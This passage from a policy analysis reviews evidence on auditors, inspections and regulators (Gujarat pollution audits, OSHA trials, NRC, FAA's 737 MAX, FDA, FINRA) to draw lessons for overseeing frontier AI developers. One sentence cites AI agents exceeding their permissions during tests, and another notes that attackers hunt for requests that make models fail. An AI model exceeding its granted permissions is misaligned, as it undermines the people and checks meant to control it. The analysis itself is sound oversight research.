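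The new system's incentives were enough to change auditors' reports, even without attracting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

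About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions directly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) That is a large change relative to the legal limit. At plants that discharged wastewater without further treatment, one standard deviation of a common measure of organic waste was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fifth of a standard deviation was about 41, more than the limit of 30.

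The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

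More surprisingly, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them probably remained over the limit. This is because the board's penalties were much harsher for extreme polluters. When it found a plant slightly over the limit, it usually sent a letter or a citation, and fewer than 10 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 percent.

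In Becker's terms, honest audits raised the chance of a penalty (*p*), but a plant slightly over the limit mainly risked a letter, so the expected penalty (*p* × *F*) stayed small. The dirtiest plants risked losing their power supply, a credible threat because the board had disconnected about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest auditors reporting to a body without such powers would probably have had little effect on emissions.

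### Which change mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If auditors had only received higher fees, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. With rechecking alone, they would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants would have continued to choose their auditors.

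The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no random comparison. Rechecking seems to have mattered too. After the engineers rechecked an audit firm's work at a plant under the old system, the firm tended to report more accurately at other plants under that system.

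The new system could not help with plants that skipped the audit. Each year, about 30 percent of plants in both groups submitted no audit report, even though the board could close a plant for this. Some had reason to think the rule didn't cover them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding the audit.

Two years may also have been too short for the engineers to start colluding with the auditors they checked, and nobody was rechecking the engineers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The board was convinced enough to issue guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce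 pollution*, a press release from the research network behind the study.

### More inspections, chosen at random

The same researchers ran a second experiment with the board at the same time, on its own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

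Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong places. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate is less secure than a direct comparison of two randomly assigned groups, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and inspectors behave.

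The inspectors' judgement was valuable but based on poor information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Together, the two experiments suggest that a regulator short of money should get more accurate information before it pays for more visits, at least where it already knows roughly who the worst offenders are.

A regulator still has reason to follow Baldwin and Black's advice to inspect some companies at random, because random visits show it what it has been missing and can reduce its total effect only slightly. Suppose a regulator makes 100 inspections a year and switches 10 of them from targeted to random. If a random visit achieves a third as much as a targeted one, the regulator loses about 7 percent of its total effect but gets an unbiased sample of companies it would otherwise have ignored.

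### Workplace safety inspections

Safety agencies in the United States inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee. They tend to visit the most dangerous ones, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would make inspections appear to cause injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying California, where officials had randomly selected some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection.

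They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not had a random inspection, using records from 1996 to 2006. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. They found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect on jobs, but probably not a large one. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That estimate depends on the California result holding much more widely.

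The study is not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't have the list officials had drawn names from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected workplaces. In a review of the paper, the US Department of Labor therefore rates its causal evidence as moderate, although injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

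In a later study, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from a group whose injury rates were typically two to four times the national average. The same three researchers followed 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* the main result that selection for an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over the year of selection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

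OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces. Adjusting for this raises the estimated reduction in injuries to 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, gives a much higher number. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. Part of the difference is probably because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the simple comparison understate the effect. Still, the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3 percent figure, so it is the better test of whether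 inspections work at all.

Other evidence on the same federal programme is mixed. OSHA put workplaces on its priority list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above the cutoff with nearly identical ones just below. Those above were 23 percentage points more likely to have a planned inspection. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers, a fall of about 20 percent. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff. A 2016 report by Summit Consulting used a similar method on data collected in 2007 and found small effects that could be due to chance. Li and Singleton get much the same result when they use only that year's data. They note that most earlier studies found little or no effect.

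Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain and may be only a few percent. Better targeting could increase it. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same number of visits. They estimate that choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented almost as many. They explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, that OSHA usually relies on a workplace's past record, which can be out of date by the time an inspector arrives.

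### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

The Gujarat audits are the best evidence against letting AI developers choose their own auditors. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would still let developers choose, and would rely on government to weed out lenient regulators. Gujarat's board could similarly withdraw an auditor's certification, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. A government could instead charge every developer a fee, assign the auditors itself and pay them a fixed amount, whatever they report.

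An AI regulator should also monitor what developers pay for audits, which it could do even if it can't test models itself. If an audit's price is less than the cost of the staff time and computing needed to run the tests, the auditor is probably not running them.

Assigning auditors at random is harder when few people are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and one firm could replace another fairly easily because they all took the same measurements. An AI auditor would need months to learn how a particular developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues expect this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the developer, so rechecking the auditor's work would matter more.

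The small number of companies could also help, because each auditor in a concentrated market has more reputation to lose and so may report honestly even when the client pays. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not ensured reliable reporting without oversight.

### Rechecking without a meter

Rechecking 20 percent of readings strongly deters an auditor who falsifies many of them. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent. An auditor of an AI model might need to hide only one finding, such as the model's ability to help make a pathogen, and there would be an 80 percent chance that no one rechecks it. Since there are only a few frontier models, a regulator could recheck every important finding instead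 of a sample.

But the recheck has to measure the same thing as the audit. Gujarat's engineers tested for the same pollutants, in the same places, with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because one may be better at drawing out its abilities. An accuracy bonus based on agreement with the recheck could then penalise a skilled auditor for finding a dangerous ability that a weaker evaluator failed to reproduce.

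AI tests are easier to recheck than pollution readings. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a regulator with a stored copy of the model can rerun the same test under nearly the same conditions. This would show whether the auditor reported the result honestly, though not whether the test was good enough to find the danger.

With so few developers, a regulator can visit all of them, so inspectors would use their discretion to choose which internal models, test logs and employees to check at each company. The Gujarat and OSHA results suggest that the regulator should use its best information to choose most of these checks. A developer might learn to predict or influence those choices, though, so the regulator should pick some logs at random. It can't yet copy OSHA's machine-learning approach, which needs records from thousands of inspections and the injuries that followed.

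### Small samples and rare disasters

These studies could measure success because pollution and injuries are common, but they provide little evidence about the worst outcomes. Li and Singleton found their clearest effect on an injury rate that excludes deaths, and the federal trial's main measure was injuries that kept people off work. Factories with fewer such injuries may or may not have fewer explosions. An AI regulator could likewise count minor incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions during a test, but it wouldn't know whether preventing them also prevented a catastrophe.

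The small number of developers would make an experiment like Gujarat's very hard to interpret. Suppose a government assigned auditors to three of six developers, picked at random, and let the other three choose their own. Even if the reform had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three developers with assigned auditors did better than all three others, because there are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six. With four developers, split two and two, the chance would be 1 in 6. The federal safety trial produced an ambiguous result even with more than 13,000 workplaces.

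A more promising experiment would randomise tests rather than companies. A developer runs many safety tests on each model. A regulator could randomly choose some kinds of test and tell auditors in advance that it would recheck those and not the others. It could then secretly rerun a sample from both groups and compare how often the auditors' reports were wrong. The same auditors would work under both conditions, as some did in Gujarat, so the experiment wouldn't need hundreds of developers.

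## The record of nuclear, aviation and drug regulators

Evidence on how whole regulators perform has to come from history, because a field experiment can test a change to inspections but can't randomly assign entire agencies and follow them for decades. Proposals for an AI regulator often cite three US agencies: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Each can keep a product out of use until the company has shown that it is safe, which is the power a frontier AI regulator would need most.

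People cite these three agencies because they are famous, so they are not a representative sample of regulators. Nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without them, either. Their records are therefore better evidence of how a regulator can fail than of how much good it does.

| | NRC | FAA | FDA (drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Building or running a reactor | Flying a new aircraft design | Testing a drug on people; selling it |
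| Who does the checking | Agency staff, some based at the plant | Largely the manufacturer's employees | Agency staff, using the company's trials |
| Who pays | Mostly licence holders | Mostly taxes on air travel | Drug companies and taxpayers |
| Who else takes part | Affected people, through hearings; expert advisers | Accident investigators; foreign regulators | Expert advisers; petitioners |
| A major failure | Davis-Besse, 2002 | 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Vioxx, 2004 |

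### Promoting an industry and policing it

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the 1960s, critics attacked the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting as too weak, according to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January, according to the official history *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The FAA also had a legal duty to promote air travel until 1996, when Congress removed it after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

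A later government can partly undo such a split. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order cites a 2024 act of Congress in making "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, and directs the agency to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The following month, Trump fired one of the five commissioners. *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency's chairman tried to reassure lawmakers worried that the NRC was losing its independence. An AI regulator would be open to the same pressure from a government that sees AI as a race with other countries.

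### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC is large for the number of companies it oversees. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives a 2026 budget of $971 million and the equivalent of 2,802 full-time staff. For 2027 the agency requests $892 million, 85 percent of it from fees, and 2,606 staff. About 1,280 of those staff would work on operating reactors, or roughly 13 for each of the country's 95, although they also oversee 29 smaller facilities such as research reactors.

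Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants. Each plant has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and ask employees about safety concerns. The NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff, makes them disclose earlier relationships, and reassigns them after seven years at most. An inspector based at an AI developer could read test logs and talk to researchers every day, and would see models that the company uses only internally.

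The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the power to shut it down, but did not prevent a near-disaster there. In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to limit the owner's financial losses, and that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act. An AI regulator would often have to decide whether to act without such proof, because a test rarely proves that a model will cause harm.

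In March, the NRC (2026) approved changes that it estimates will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, though every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time but find very little. Those inspections may be unnecessary, or they may find little because plants behave well when they expect a visit, and the inspection records can't show which. The NRC could have tested this by first cutting hours at a random half of the plants.

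The NRC is also phasing out its programme of simulating a terrorist attack on every plant once every three years. Plant managers will run the exercises while the NRC watches. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and says the industry's trade association had lobbied for the change for years. The lobbying is some evidence of capture, but the president's order to reduce burdens on plants might have led to the same decision anyway.

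The NRC also lost 335 staff in fiscal year 2025, partly because of a government-wide resignation scheme, and hired 105. Its budget document describes a longer-term problem as well: the agency recruits well at entry level and spends heavily on training, but struggles to keep people as they near their peak value to private employers.

### Did caution stop nuclear building?

AI developers that object to licensing are likely to cite nuclear power. According to the 2025 executive order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the costs of doing so.

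It also accuses the agency of drawing out its reviews to collect more in fees. The NRC does charge by the hour, and American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports a proposed rate of $336 for 2026, or $154 for certain activities. But Congress sets the agency's budget and requires total fees to roughly match that budget, apart from some excluded activities. If hourly bills bring in more, the annual fees on existing plants bring in less, so a slow review mostly changes who pays.

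The best evidence against the order's account is the NRC's list of *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*. Between 2012 and 2018, the agency licensed 14 new reactors. Companies built only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, although they had permission to build all 14. The holders of six of the other licences asked the NRC to cancel them, and the remaining six reactors are still unbuilt.

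The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, counters in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that regulation made the reactors too expensive to build even with a licence. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase for one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987. A government database they cite attributes the increase to several causes, including new safety rules, design changes made during construction to meet them, poor planning and low morale. The cost of the concrete building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

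The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* reports that the two largest US manufacturers received 115 reactor orders from 1970 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978. The NRC opened in 1975, but electricity companies were also learning then that plants were costing more than twice the predicted price, so the timing doesn't show whether regulation caused the drop. Regulation probably added substantially to the cost of nuclear power, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of the decline. Changing the rules halfway through a project seems to have been particularly expensive. An AI regulator could avoid some of this expense by setting the tests for a model before the developer starts training it, and changing them only if a serious new danger appears.

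The order's remedy is faster licensing. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and can't charge for hours above a fixed cap, so it bears the cost of running late. The order also requires it to streamline the public hearings in which people whom a reactor could affect can challenge its licence. Challengers pay for their own lawyers and experts, so the hearings already favoured well-funded opponents. The agency's independent committee of reactor experts will also see fewer cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule under which the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts if the agency can tell in advance which applications are unusual. It would save little time in AI, because nearly every frontier model can do something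 that earlier ones couldn't.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work. A manufacturer selects some of its own employees to approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, and continues to pay them. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had about 1,500 such employees and that the FAA office overseeing them had a staff of about 45.

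This system has coexisted with a very good safety record. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A House committee and the inspector general traced what happened:

1. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on the 737 and mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, the nose then rose too easily.
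2. Boeing added flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version worked only at high speed. It needed two signals, a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.
3. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now force the nose down, and do it again each time the pilots corrected it.
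4. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA.
5. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to make the MAX look like the older 737.
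6. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS again and again on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died.
7. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so.

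Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents that described the 2016 change in detail. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. So the FAA was partly at fault for failing to pass on what some of its staff knew. The same thing could easily happen in AI if a developer gave an evaluator one version of a model and then retrained it or connected it to new tools before release. A regulator should require the developer to report such changes and should send the reports to whoever judged the original tests.

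Like the auditors in Gujarat, Boeing's delegated employees depended for their income on the company they were checking. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The law also protects these employees from interference and restricts delegation for new kinds of design until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

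The results so far are mixed. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against delegated employees, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and furloughs. A month earlier, part of the fuselage had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing and also found the FAA's inspections ineffective. This was a manufacturing error, so it is little evidence of whether the reforms to design approval worked. Two more versions of the MAX were still waiting for certification at the end of 2025, years behind schedule, which may mean that those reforms made the FAA more careful or just slower.

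### Approval before sale, and who pays for it

The FDA is strong because a company can't sell a new drug without its permission. Congress gave it this power in stages. In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe, but let them sell it after 60 days if the FDA hadn't objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA can also stop a company from testing a drug on people, which gives it control years before the drug is sold.

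For a long time the FDA had much less power over a drug once it was on sale. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial the following year suggested a risk of heart attacks, but the FDA couldn't order a new warning and spent more than a year negotiating one. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. The FDA had the severe powers at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, such as withdrawing a drug's approval, but too few of the intermediate ones. Congress didn't give it the power to require label changes and further studies until 2007.

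The FDA used to review drugs slowly because it had too few staff. Since 1992, drug companies have paid a fee, now more than $4 million, for most new drug applications. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the number of reviewers had grown by 77 percent in eight years and that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14. A 2003 study by Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that extra staff shortened reviews by about the same amount whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could therefore have sped up reviews without the fees by funding the extra staff from taxes.

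Critics think the fees have weakened the agency. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of whether the FDA could be a model for AI regulation, calls the fees a prime example of the risk of industry capture. It cites an estimate that they fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. That is plausible for drug review, but the share is nearer half for the whole agency, which also regulates food. A company owes the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so it can't directly buy an approval. AI Now is more concerned that the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to spend the money, and then reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. The FDA meets with the public much less often.

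The deadlines may affect safety. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, so the evidence is suggestive at most. An AI regulator that needs industry money could charge developers a fee without negotiating the terms with them. Congress could set the amount by a formula, as it largely does for the NRC, and give developers no say in how the regulator spends it.

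Outside experts advise the FDA in public meetings, but the agency doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm even though almost none of its advisers thought the evidence showed that the drug worked. Three of them resigned. Because the advisers had voted in public, people could see that the agency had overruled them.

### Powers that came after disasters

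Congress strengthened the FDA after the poisonings of 1937 and again after thalidomide. It created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and changed the agency's duties after the ValuJet and 737 MAX crashes. The NRC put much more emphasis on operator training and emergency planning after half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission was an exception, because political criticism was enough to bring it about without an accident.

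These agencies are the result of decades of corrections. An AI regulator that copied their current form would have their powers on paper from the start, but not the trained staff, accident records or habits that make those powers useful. Waiting for disasters to supply these would be a terrible plan if the first one could kill millions of people. Near-miss reports could replace some of this experience, provided that developers are honest in them.

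### What gate does a model pass through?

The AI Now study drew on a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, so its comparison with AI rests on informed opinion rather than measurements. Its main point is that every drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a drug, and AI has no equivalent requirement. For instance, the US government must certify cloud services that hold federal data, but a company that sells only to the public doesn't need that certification.

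A legislature could require developers to get permission before they first sell a model or release it publicly. AI Now notes that controlling sales may be legally safer in the United States than controlling marketing, because marketing is a form of speech. But a requirement that applies only at sale would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The FDA's control over human trials suggests adding an earlier requirement, such as permission before a developer gives a new model broad access to the developer's own systems.

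It's also unclear who would need approval. AI Now points out that counting every company that builds an AI system for its own use would make Walmart an AI company. Many other companies adapt an existing model. Requiring approval only from frontier developers makes the process manageable, but a customer could then remove a model's safeguards after it was approved.

American courts are also an obstacle, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision freed judges from having to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. AI Now therefore recommends that any new statute expressly authorize the agency to interpret its terms. Otherwise, a developer could spend years in court disputing whether its system counts as a "frontier model".

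*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approving frontier models before release, and proposes introducing the system in stages and preparing the regulator before it approves any models. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* suggests that requiring developers to keep proper records would itself be a major improvement, because a regulator could later use the records to prove a breach.

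### Safe and effective for what?

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. That lets it compare benefits with risks. It might accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a headache pill. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that safety and effectiveness have to be assessed together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems work.

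This approach transfers well to AI with a single purpose. By 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, each for a stated medical use. Frontier models have no stated use. The same model might write software, advise a patient and help someone plan an attack, so no trial could weigh all its benefits against all its harms. It would be more workable for the frontier regulator to judge only the severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while existing agencies decide whether a product built on the model is effective in medicine or aviation. But the frontier regulator would then have no measure of the benefits lost to delay, so it could become as cautious as critics say the NRC is.

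Showing that an AI model is safe is also harder. If a test of *n* randomly chosen cases produces no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reaction therefore rules out, at that confidence, a rate above about 1 in 1,000. A model that handled 30,000 test requests without a dangerous answer could still give one in every 10,000 responses. At a billion requests a day, that would be 100,000 dangerous answers.

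Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that real requests resemble those in the test. Attackers search for requests that make a model fail and share the ones that work. Drug regulators rarely face this kind of deliberate effort. The closest precedent is probably the NRC's simulated attacks, in which a trained team tried to get past a plant's guards.

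## The record of financial self-regulation and the plans to copy it for AI

In 2026, US officials and AI developers proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Unlike the NRC, the FAA and the FDA, which are government agencies, FINRA is a private organisation. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. FINRA operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The model appeals for AI because developers have the money and many of the experts that a government testing body would lack. FINRA's record suggests that such a body can work, but largely because of a legal power that the AI plans have either postponed or dropped.

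### How FINRA works

At the end of 2024, FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It has roughly 4,000 staff and costs more than $1 billion a year to run. Firms fund it through fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume, so a firm can't withhold money over a decision it dislikes.

FINRA examines the riskiest firms every year and the others at least once every four years. Between visits, it can order a firm or a broker to hand over documents or testify. Members who refuse can lose the right to work in the industry, but FINRA cannot subpoena outsiders. It can also censure, fine, suspend or expel a member. It ordered roughly $60 million in fines in 2024. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. In a typical year it expels a handful of firms and bars more than a hundred people.

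The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Fines don't take effect until the SEC has ruled, but expulsions used to take effect at once. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably couldn't make such a drastic decision without prior government review. A private AI body that blocked a release might face the same objection. Its government supervisor would then need people who could judge a disputed test quickly.

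### Why brokers can't leave

Federal law bars almost all brokers from doing business with the public unless they belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary stockbrokers. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form an association and let members refuse non-members the discounts they gave each other, which made it expensive to stay out. From 1964, brokers could choose direct regulation by the SEC instead. Congress made membership mandatory in 1983 by abolishing that option.

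A self-regulatory body can collect larger fines if membership is compulsory. Suppose membership of a voluntary AI body is worth $200 million to a developer, in reputation and easier sales. If the body fined it $500 million, the developer would do better to resign than pay. The fine in Becker's condition therefore can't exceed $200 million, which wouldn't deter the invented developer that gains $250 million by skipping a test, even if it were certain to be caught. If the law barred non-members from a US market worth $20 billion to the developer, the developer would pay the $500 million.

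From 2004, the SEC ran a voluntary programme in which the five largest US investment banks could agree to let it supervise their whole group, including parts it had no legal power to oversee. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to emergency sales, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could opt out. But the SEC's supervision was also weak, so making the programme compulsory might not have saved the banks.

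Even with compulsory membership, an AI body would find it harder to expel members than FINRA does. When FINRA expels one of its 3,200 member firms, the firm's customers can go elsewhere. An AI body might have six members, some of which supply the government. If the members shared the body's costs equally, expelling one would also cut the body's income by a sixth.

### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

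FINRA took over in 2007 from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which had failed badly as a regulator in the 1990s. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to fill at least half its board seats with people from outside the industry.

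The two economists could find the pattern because researchers had access to the price quotations. If an AI body kept its test results confidential, outsiders could not look for similar patterns, but the body could at least publish how many models it tested and how many it objected to.

A later failure came from a gap in the rules' scope. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion by selling certificates of deposit from an offshore bank through a US brokerage that was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that staff had received serious complaints from 2003 onwards but had not investigated them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities. Staff at an AI body that covers only public releases could similarly ignore a warning about a model that a developer uses only internally.

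FINRA publishes the disciplinary records of individual brokers. Using these records, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 percent of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Whether this is too lenient depends on how serious the offences were. The study was possible only because the records are public, and none of the AI plans includes a commitment to publish similar records.

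### When the company being rated pays

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used the gap between these dates as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. The difference disappeared once both agencies charged issuers, because Standard & Poor's ratings rose.

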